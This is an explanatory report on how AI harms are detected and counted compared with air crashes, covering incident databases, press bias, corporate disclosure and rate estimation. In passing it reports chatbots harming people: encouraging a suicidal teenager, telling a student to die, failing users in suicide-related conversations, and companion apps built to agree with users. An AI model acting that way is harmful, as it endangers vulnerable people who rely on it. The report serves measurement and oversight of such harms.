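# How AI harms are detected and counted, compared with air crashes

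## What it takes for a harm to be counted: air crashes and AI systems compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm people. A chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, or face-recognition software leads the police to arrest the wrong man. Governments, companies and researchers would like to know how often such things happen and whether they are becoming more frequent. At present nobody can tell them with much confidence, because no authority keeps a full list. The public records that exist are partial, most of their entries come from news articles, and their totals disagree. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from a community of contributors, at 1,460 incidents. The rival monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries,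 stood at 9,218. (An incident, in this field, is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm.)

AI harms are usually contrasted with commercial aviation, where almost every fatal airliner crash is recorded. This is due as much to the nature of a crash as to the diligence of the people who keep the records.

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, took off from Ahmedabad at 1:38:39 p.m. Republic World's *One Year On, Final Answers Elusive* (2026) describes the next half-minute, drawing on the investigators' preliminary report. Three seconds after lift-off, the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other. A pilot called mayday at 1:39:05, and the flight recording stopped six seconds later. Airport cameras filmed the climb. The aircraft crashed into a medical college hostel, killing 241 people on board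 and 19 on the ground (Patel, *Final AI171 crash report only after full probe, international review*, 2026). One passenger survived.

The comparable AI case has to be hypothetical, since nobody can cite a real harm that nobody noticed. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but spread thinly over many people. None has the money to pursue a claim, and no journalist takes an interest. Eventually the lender replaces the system, and nobody ever names the pattern.

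### Five steps to a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with a series of filters. Somebody must first be able to detect the harm, and somebody must then attribute it to the failure of an AI system. A record of the harm, such as a log entry, a complaint or a doctor's note, must be created and survive. That record must reach a person who discloses it, and the people or programs that run the database must capture the disclosure. A harm that fails at any one of these points is not counted.

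The credit-scoring harm has trouble at all five. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and lenders reject people every day, so the pattern shows up only if someone compares postcodes. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may not know that a model made the decision. The lender probably has the scores on file, but it has little reason to publish them and may delete them along with the old system. If a local newspaper did run the story, it would be in the local language, while the public databases lean towards events reported in English.

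Because the filters act in sequence, their effects multiply. Mengesha and colleagues make this point without attaching numbers to it, so the numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that people notice half of all harms of a certain kind, and trace a fifth of those they notice to an AI system. Half of the traced cases leave a lasting record. Somebody discloses 30 per cent of the records, and a database captures 30 per cent of the disclosures. Then

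0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0045,

which is about 1 harm in 220. This product is the reporting probability, the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in a given record. Each factor is conditional on the one before it: the 0.2 is the chance of attribution for a harm that someone has already noticed.

None of the five figures looks extremely low on its own, so it is easy to underestimate how small their product is. Improving any one of them would also have a limited effect. If the database's editors captured every disclosed case, the product would rise only to 0.015, or 1 in 67. Perfect attribution would increase the product fivefold, but still only 1 harm in 44 would be counted. For a fatal airliner crash, every factor is close to 1. If each were 0.999, the product would be 0.995.

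Mengesha and colleagues add a sixth filter, whether a report meets the database's own definition of an incident. Unlike the other five, it reflects a choice by the compilers rather than a gap in what they know. Aviation also has this filter, and it had an unusual effect on the count of Air India 171.

### Why a fatal crash passes every step

Detecting the Ahmedabad crash took no effort because a large jet had hit a building in a city in daylight. Attributing the harm to the flight was also quick, since the wreck had a registration and a flight number, and the airline knew that 242 people had boarded. The onboard recorders preserved the flight data and the pilots' voices.

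International rules also required disclosure. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains, sets the common rules for accident investigation. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. The state where a crash happens must protect the evidence, and investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its preliminary report on 12 July 2025, the thirtieth day after the crash.

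The final report on the Air India crash is late. Annex 13, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026), requires a state that misses the 12-month deadline to make a public statement of progress on each anniversary. Reuters' *L'enquête sur le crash d'Air India qui a fait 260 morts* (2026) reports that the Indian government's lawyer told the Supreme Court in November 2026 that the inquiry was in its final stage. The preliminary report had not established why the fuel switches moved, so the crash has been on the record for nearly a year and a half without an explanation. Aviation can count a crash before anyone knows its cause. With AI harms, counting is harder to separate from explaining, because somebody has to form a view of what the system contributed before the event counts as an AI incident.

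The definition of an accident is what makes this separation possible. The thirteenth edition of Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has been in force since 28 November 2024. For a crewed aircraft, an accident is an occurrence associated with its operation, between the moment anyone boards with the intention of flight and the moment everyone has got off, that meets at least one of these conditions:

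- A person dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from contact with any part of it, or from its jet blast. Natural causes, self-inflicted injuries, injuries that other people inflict and stowaways in hiding do not count.
- The aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that affects its strength, performance or handling and would normally call for major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

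An air accident is counted regardless of fault. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, reproduces the notes that settle borderline cases. An injury counts as fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident, and an aircraft counts as missing once the official search has ended without locating the wreckage.

The clause on missing aircraft allows a crash to count even if no one saw it. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished on its way to Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. FlightGlobal reported that Malaysia's government formally declared the disappearance an accident on 29 January 2015, after 327 days without a sign of the aircraft. Officials relied on satellite data that placed the jet over the remote southern Indian Ocean. The case led Australian officials to seek a clearer definition. The aircraft's absence had been obvious within hours, though, because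 people in Beijing were waiting for it. Few AI harms leave such an obvious absence, because nobody has a list of the outcomes that should have occurred.

### What the latest counts contain

Two organisations publish well-known yearly totals of airliner accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 101 accidents worldwide in 2025, including 12 fatal ones that killed 420 passengers and crew and 33 people on the ground. The Foundation, an independent body, counts accidents to any aircraft model certified to carry more than 14 passengers. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 36 accidents for the same year, including three fatal ones that killed 67 people on board and 16 others.

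Air India 171 accounts for the largest part of the gap in deaths. Boeing leaves out occurrences officially categorized as "unknown or undetermined" until the investigation settles on something else, and the working group that assigns the categories had put the Ahmedabad crash there. Boeing's table therefore omits the deadliest crash of the year, although cameras had filmed it and Boeing built the aircraft. Boeing gives the reason in a note under the table. Other differences are also matters of scope. Boeing covers only jets above 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) and excludes those built in China, the Soviet Union or its successor states because it lacks operating data for them. It also leaves out non-fatal turbulence injuries, and turbulence accounts for 26 of the Foundation's 101 accidents. A small turboprop that crashed off Honduras in March 2025, killing 12 of the 17 people aboard, appears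 only in the Foundation's total.

The two lists can differ even on a single crash. For the cargo jet that crashed at Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, the Foundation gives 12 dead on the ground and Boeing gives 11. A death after the thirty-day limit could account for the difference, though neither publisher explains it. A patient reader can still reconcile the two lists crash by crash. That would be far harder with the two AI databases, which may split one event across several entries or combine several events in one.

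### Where the crash record thins out

Records of fatal airliner crashes are nearly complete, but records of less serious accidents and smaller aircraft are less so. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges aviation records from 128 sources into 279,485 occurrences. Four data files from one American agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, supply 61 per cent of the source records, a share that reflects which agencies publish their data as much as where crashes happen. The agency has also purged minor cases from before 2001. The well-known global compilations exclude most accidents to private light aircraft through thresholds of size or damage. They also draw partly on the press, and Kolomiiets cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer.

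Reporting of events below the accident threshold is voluntary or weakly enforced. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots flying in Greece gave fear of blame and worry about their careers as reasons for not reporting. Airlines still find some of these lesser events through flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flight data.

Air accidents are counted more consistently than they are investigated, even when they are serious. Flight Safety Foundation finds that authorities have released final reports for about 58 per cent of the airliner accidents of 2020 to 2024, and for about 41 per cent of the fatal ones. Kolomiiets cites a similar figure, 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents in 2018 to 2023, but warns that it does not measure how many accidents go uncounted. The figure covers only accidents that the classifiers already knew about, and an event with no final report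 can still be in the databases.

Some AI harms resemble crashes, which also weakens the contrast. A fatal collision involving a self-driving car happens in public, leaves a damaged vehicle and brings in a regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues put it among the events most likely to reach a database. Cases of algorithmic discrimination that surface through lawsuits are less likely to reach one. The credit-scoring case is among the least likely, along with other harms that are slow, diffuse or get little attention from the English-language press.

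### The vocabulary of incomplete counts

Epidemiologists call finding and recording cases *ascertainment*. *Ascertainment bias* is the distortion that arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to be recorded. Suppose two AI harms each affect 10,000 people in a year, one with the reporting probability of 0.0045 worked out above and the other with a probability of 0.2. The database will show 45 cases of the first and 2,000 of the second, and a reader who takes these counts at face value will think the second harm is about 44 times as common. Ascertainment bias can also distort trends. If journalists start asking about AI whenever something goes wrong, and the probability that a harm is attributed to AI rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the count will double even though the harm is no more common.

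Flight Safety Foundation lists 289 cases from 2020 to 2024 of fire or overheating in lithium batteries that passengers carried aboard aircraft. Of these, 245, or 85 per cent, occurred in the United States. American passengers carry a smaller share of the world's power banks than that, so reports from the United States probably reach the Foundation's database more readily. The Foundation warns that its data are unlikely to be exhaustive. In 2025 the annual total rose to 101 and the American share fell to 59 per cent, so some of the apparent rise may be due to other countries starting to report.

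Two further measures describe how well a detection method performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that it finds, and *positive predictive value* is the share of the cases it flags that turn out to be real. Suppose a company's chatbot caused 1,000 harms last year, and a search of its logs flags 400 conversations, of which 100 involve real harms. The sensitivity is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent, and the positive predictive value is 100 out of 400, or 25 per cent. A reviewer can work out the positive predictive value by reading the 400 flagged conversations, but calculating the sensitivity requires the true total of harms, which in practice nobody knows.

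*Exposure* is the amount of use during which the harm could have occurred, measured in flights, miles or conversations. Dividing harms by exposure gives a *harm rate*. Boeing reports 33.1 million departures in 2025, so the three fatal accidents it counts come to one per 11 million departures. Including Air India 171, which it leaves out, raises the rate to one per 8.3 million. One crash changes the rate considerably when crashes are this rare. For most kinds of AI harm, both the number of harms and the exposure are unavailable. Mengesha and colleagues note that figures on how many people use a given system, or how many decisions it makes, either do not exist or are not public.

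People who work on the problem disagree about what to do, with five broad views among them. Compilers of incident databases think that news reports, though biased, already give a usable public record of what can go wrong. Their critics reply that a count of incidents means little unless it is divided by how much the systems are used. A third group wants the law to require companies to disclose serious harms, much as Annex 13 requires states to investigate crashes. A fourth would rely less on reports and search the records of AI systems for harms that nobody reported. A fifth would use surveys and public statistics to measure total harm across whole populations instead of looking at individual cases.

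## The case for counting AI harms from news reports

Compilers of incident databases use news reports because journalists already write about chatbots that give dangerous advice and cars that brake for no reason. Anyone can collect the articles without waiting for a new law or a company's consent. Three public collections work this way: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). They gather articles by different methods, which greatly affects their totals.

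### How the three collections work

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor reviews it before publication. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters have sent one report, a handful have sent hundreds each, and the busiest are current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a few people happen to read.

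An entry needs only an allegation of harm or near harm, as long as the contributor has a plausible argument for it. Incident 8, for example, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights and is listed as a near harm. The editors separately file warnings about harms that have not yet happened as "issues", which the OECD calls hazards.

Articles about the same event share one incident number. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Deciding what counts as one event is harder. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government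 resigned. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and the database has one entry for all of it. The paper, written by editors of the database, also proposes a category called "variants" for incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. If a translation program made the same sexist error for thousands of users, the database could attach the repeats to one main entry.

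The OECD uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. Another OECD page gives over a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, so it is unclear how much news the count draws on. An AI system then picks out the events that involve AI and sorts them by country, sector, severity and type of harm. Nobody has to submit anything, and the same rules apply to every article, but the rules do change. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a procedure that the monitor used only until November 2024, so comparing totals from before and after that date mixes two methods.

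AIAAIC is closer to the AI Incident Database. The public can suggest cases, its editors choose which to include, and most of the material comes from the general and trade press. Its name suggests a wider scope that includes controversies as well as incidents, and automation as well as AI.

The OECD's software collects much faster than the AI Incident Database's editors do. The database had grown to 1,597 incidents by 27 July 2026, according to the full copy used in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). It had added an average of about 38 new entries a month since March 2025. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to the trade-press article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

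A larger total can include more entries that do not belong. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three collections as they stood in early September 2026. They used language models to check whether an AI system had contributed to an actual harm in each OECD entry, and to combine entries about the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, with 2,872 from the two edited collections and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor alone. Mengesha and colleagues give a total of 9,218 incidents for the OECD's monitor, so at least a third of these must have failed the check, repeated one another, or matched incidents already in the edited collections.

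### A record that companies do not control

The strongest argument for using news reports is that the companies involved cannot veto them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point out that journalists are independent of the companies and can publish findings that go against corporate interests. Their examples include investigations of the Dutch scandal and of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

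Research on securities filings suggests that a record of AI harms would be short if it depended on the companies. Firms listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies, puts the share that mention AI risk at 4 per cent in 2020 and over 43 per cent in 2024, though many of the passages are generic.

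Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether companies also report harms that have already happened. They tried to match each of the 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 to a listed American company. They matched 307 incidents to 21 companies, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta accounted for more than half of these incidents. Most of the unmatched incidents involved private firms, individuals, or organisations they could not identify with confidence. For each matched incident, they then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months.

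| What the company's filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3 per cent, left a specific trace. A second coder disagreed about all three of the legal cases, and the reported range is five to seven. The few disclosures mostly concerned large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the disclosures, and neither did any of the 57 involving errors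 by generative AI.

The search seems to have been sound. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents without a disclosure and found no missed disclosures, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7 per cent. The companies' omissions do not show that any of them broke a rule, since an event can be too small to matter to investors and no American law required companies to report AI incidents in this period.

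Allmendinger and colleagues set an easier test. They asked whether a company's filings had ever mentioned the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in the next report. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to filings, half belonged to a type that the company never disclosed. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings before and after these incidents covered the first type of harm but not the second.

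Across the whole sample, the companies disclosed the relevant risk type for 67 per cent of system failures but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. The share of incidents whose risk type the companies did not mention fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. This kind of disclosure cannot cover most AI incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involve no company that files with the American securities regulator. OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

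These results support the compilers' claim that a record based on corporate consent would be nearly empty. They show less about how complete the news-based record is, because both studies begin with incidents journalists had already found. Neither study could detect a harm that a company disclosed and the press overlooked, or one that neither the company nor the press reported.

### A minimum count

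Defenders also value the databases as a lower bound. If editors have documented 1,597 incidents, at least that many have occurred, however many went unreported. This holds only if each entry is a real and separate event, which the entry rules do not guarantee. Entries include allegations that may turn out to be false and near harms in which nobody was hurt. The cleaned total from Allmendinger and colleagues is a better candidate for a minimum, although any errors in the news reports would carry over into it.

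But a single entry can cover many victims. The Dutch scandal, for example, counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues observe that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely invents facts. The number of entries is therefore a minimum for the number of recorded episodes, and it is far below the number of people harmed.

### How editors handle uncertain cause and severity

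News reports often leave out facts an investigator would want, such as which version of a model was running or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an outside editor, such as those in a company's logs, from facts that are unattainable even for the company. The company may not have useful logs, somebody may have destroyed them, or a customer may have modified the system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that a legal duty to report would not remove the problem.

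The hardest part is establishing that an AI system caused a harm, because nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without it. The editors therefore include cases where someone has alleged a connection, without first settling whether it was real. They compare this with aviation and cybersecurity, where people report incidents despite similar doubts. The comparison with aviation is loose, because a crash counts as an accident before anyone knows its cause.

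Paeth and colleagues leave it to annotators to record how certain the facts are, using two classification schemes applied after the database's basic editing rules. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes. Its annotators label each cause as known or potential, quote the passage they relied on in the news report and explain their reasoning, so a later reader can revise the judgement. The other scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly. Clearer definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

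These schemes are careful, but in 2024 they covered only 188 and 214 incidents respectively out of more than 750. Two years later, Chincholikar and Chawla needed severity ratings for their 307 incidents, found existing ones for 40, and had to grade the rest themselves. A user who downloads the database and counts rows gives an unproven allegation the same weight as a documented death.

### What the press selects

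The main objection to this method is that journalists do not choose stories at random. A new kind of failure is newsworthy, and a prominent case sends reporters looking for others like it, which inflates the count. Once a type of error becomes familiar, editors lose interest in it, so the count can fall even if the error now affects more people.

Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, business students at George Washington University, looked for shifts of this kind in the AI Incident Database's own articles. The database published their paper, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (2024), on its blog without peer review. They used language-processing software to turn each report into numbers, assign it topics and group similar reports. The reports from 2015 and 2016 were mostly about robots, self-driving cars, and sexism and racism in search engines. Coverage of robots then dropped sharply,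 and by 2019 attention had moved to systems with broader effects, such as predictive policing. Reports on generative AI surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

The groupings cannot show whether robots became safer or reporters lost interest in them. The number of reports fell in 2022, but the authors attribute this to a problem with data collection at the database, not a real decline in incidents. Reading the yearly totals as a measure of safety would therefore wrongly suggest an improvement.

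Allaham and colleagues studied the press directly rather than through a database. They searched for English-language articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They could download only 31,252 articles, about 17.5 per cent of those that passed their filters, because many of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. A language model identified negative effects of AI in 12,385 of the articles and sorted these effects into seven categories of risk. On a test sample of 300 effects, its choices closely matched the researchers'.

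Emphasis varied between countries for six of the seven categories, all except privacy and security. Inequality, job losses, environmental damage and similar harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles and 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones. Malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks appeared in 38.6 per cent of Australian articles and 31.1 per cent of American ones. The category that includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use received the least attention, averaging about 8 per cent.

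This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because countries may differ in the harms they actually experience. A comparison within the United States is stronger evidence, because all the outlets were covering the same country. Among 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, those with a strong right-wing bias raised social, economic and environmental harms in 25.7 per cent of articles, against 40.2 per cent for centre-right outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-wing ones. The stories within that category also differed. Right-wing outlets complained that Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported the wrongful arrest of a woman, eight months pregnant, whom face-recognition software had matched to a carjacking suspect. A database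 would hold different discrimination cases depending on which of these outlets its contributors read.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the media reports in the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes. Over time, some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A theme's share doesn't show on its own how common a harm is. If health cases made up 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, their share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent even though their number had risen by half.

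The securities research also shows how much the mix of incidents can change with the filter used. In the merged data of Allmendinger and colleagues, deliberate misuse makes up 43 per cent of all incidents, but only 8 per cent of those they could match to company filings. This is largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes name no organisation that built or ran the system. The share of failures and limitations of the AI systems rises from 13 per cent to 30 per cent. Someone who saw only the matched incidents would therefore think that system failures and limitations were a more common source of harm than misuse, which is the reverse of the pattern in the full set.

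### Uses that survive the bias

Compilers can accept most of this criticism and still defend the record, because several of its uses do not depend on how often each kind of harm gets reported. The simplest use is learning what can go wrong. The AI Incident Database includes a well-documented case of a helpline chatbot giving diet advice to people with eating disorders. That one case is enough to show a developer that this can happen, however many others there were. The database already has a checklist tool for this purpose, which retrieves past incidents involving systems similar to a planned one in their goals, methods or likely failures.

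Richards and colleagues concede that news reports usually lack the technical detail developers need to prevent a repeat. Preventing repeats was the purpose the AI Incident Database adopted from aviation. They mention one study that identified 24 sources of risk from the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, but transport investigators had published reports on that crash, and no such reports exist for most AI incidents. The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by inviting the companies involved to respond, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received a response since that effort began.

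Richards and colleagues propose using the record to study what happens after a harm. They found that 48 of the 962 incidents drew a formal response from a responsible organisation, and compared these with similar incidents that did not. Being able to identify the company behind a system did not make a response more likely. Large technology firms often both built and ran the system and said little. Deepfakes by unknown creators led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. Tentative evidence suggests that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, than individual users did. Comparing similar cases within the database avoids some of the bias, but not all, since a company's response can itself be the reason a case made the news.

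Evidence about the worst outcomes is also fairly robust, because unrecorded cases could only make the worst known outcome of any year more severe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that the most serious known incidents have gone from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2025 and 2026. This upward trend is less certain, because an earlier death that nobody connected with a chatbot would flatten it.

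The databases cannot show whether discrimination is more common than fraud, whether India has fewer AI harms than Britain, or whether this year was safer than last, unless the harms being compared are equally likely to be reported. There is no good reason to think they are. Insurers need to know how often harms occur to set prices, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they combine public reports with private data from their policyholders rather than rely on public reports alone. They also recommend using performance tests of the AI systems as a partial substitute for a history of claims.

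## The case for dividing harms by use

Critics of the incident databases argue that nobody can interpret a rising total without estimating how much people use the systems and how likely a harm is to reach the record. Those two quantities and the harm rate multiply together:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and 1 harm in 100 reaches a database. The database gains 10 entries. The next year use doubles, the developer cuts the harm rate by a fifth, and journalists take more interest, so the reporting probability rises by half. The database now gains

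2,000,000 × 0.0008 × 0.015 = 24

entries, which is 2.4 times as many (2 × 0.8 × 1.5). Someone watching the database would conclude that the problem is exploding. The actual number of harms has risen by 60 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,600, and each use has become safer.

Dividing by use does not correct for changes in how often harms are reported. Twenty-four entries over two million uses is 12 per million, up from 10, so the recorded rate has risen by a fifth while the true rate has fallen by a fifth. An analyst also needs the reporting probability, or a good reason to think it has stayed the same. Most of the published argument is about exposure, the amount of use, because nobody has even that figure for most AI systems.

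### Harms per what?

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, regards the lack of a figure for how much AI is used as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting a larger share of failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

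Sometimes nobody collects the figure needed to measure exposure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the relevant number is how many hiring decisions the software shapes, and neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it. With deepfakes, it isn't even clear what to count. The denominator could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

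Healthcare has the same problem, but it is more awkward there because hospitals could count several things, each giving a different rate. Santoro lists three: every output an AI system generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. In an invented example, a hospital has 30 harmed patients, 6,000 encounters, 10,000 AI-assisted decisions and 600,000 outputs. Its rate is 5 harms per 1,000 encounters, 3 per 1,000 decisions, or 0.05 per 1,000 outputs. If the vendor then makes the system recalculate its risk scores twice as often, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

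Santoro does not favor any one of these denominators, but he thinks better logging could make it practical to count decisions. He also wants hospitals to break the rate down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a group that fares much worse. Even a good denominator would not settle whether the AI system caused the harms in the numerator.

### A method for rough numbers

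Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom work at organisations running the project that Santoro advised, think rough figures are good enough for some purposes. Their method compares two periods, usually consecutive years, to work out whether exposure and harm per use have gone up or down. It does not try to establish the true rate of a harm.

The analyst starts by writing a question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe (SORT for short). For example, the analyst could replace "Are chatbots dangerous?" with "Among conversations in which American users seek help with suicidal thoughts, in how many does the chatbot fail to discourage them, per year?" The more specific question settles in advance what belongs in the numerator and denominator.

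The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately. The best source is an authoritative one, such as compulsory crash filings. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate, using the incident databases as a minimum for harm. If there are no usable figures, experts can suggest a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The result gets the confidence level of the weaker estimate.

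The two trends together give one of four classes:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm calls for an urgent response, while a concentrating one calls for protecting the smaller group still exposed. The names can mislead, because a "mitigating" harm may hurt more people every year if use grows faster than each use gets safer.

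### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main worked example uses the question about suicidal thoughts and compares 2024 with 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found no source that counts such conversations directly, so they estimated the number, largely from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

The estimate starts with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent of them are in the United States. Dividing the number of American users by OpenAI's share of chatbot traffic, which fell from roughly 75 to 60 per cent, gives an estimated 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying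 that rate to the whole market gives about 51,000 such conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals are roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of harm uses OpenAI's own assessment of how often its models gave an "undesired" response in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It uses a rate of 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October, after an update. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's rate gives 2.4 million failed responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

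| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failed responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failed responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harms a language model read into those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over × 5,000 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, and the class is "mitigating". (Mengesha and colleagues write the ratio upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the direction they report is correct.)

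The database figures show how misleading a raw count can be. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reports of safety tests, and three articles about a general pattern. Two of those articles account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, which is the number of people in distress, not the number whom a chatbot failed. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, which left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

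The estimate that replaces these counts rests on several assumptions:

- OpenAI's figures hold for every other chatbot, including companion apps designed to agree with their users.
- The 0.15 per cent share, which OpenAI published in October 2025, also held throughout 2024.
- Models that OpenAI did not assess, from before GPT-4o, failed as often as GPT-4o did.
- The failure share in difficult conversations applies to all relevant conversations, which probably makes the totals too high.
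- Users stayed with the default model, and long conversations went no worse than short ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do degrade over long conversations.

The assumption about other companies matters most because their share of use was growing. If they handled two-fifths of the relevant conversations in 2025 and their chatbots still failed in 60 per cent of them, the overall failure rate would have dropped to about 44 per cent instead of 33, and failed responses would have reached 5.3 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by about a quarter rather than nearly half.

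A more basic limitation is that the harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by OpenAI's failure share, so dividing it by the number of conversations returns the failure share. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's claim about its own newer models, averaged over the year and extended to its competitors. The exposure estimate does add a finding that OpenAI's percentages alone could not provide, which is that use grew faster than the models improved, so total failures rose.

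Mengesha and colleagues also attach probabilities to the result. They judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the conversation estimates by a factor of 1.5, then had a computer draw thousands of random values within those ranges. The resulting weights were 58.6 per cent for "mitigating", 9.8 per cent for "escalating" and 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable". Their reliability depends on the judgements about error. The program draws the harm and conversation estimates independently, although an error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out. This makes the result less certain than it needs to be, but the method makes no specific allowance for errors in OpenAI's failure figures.

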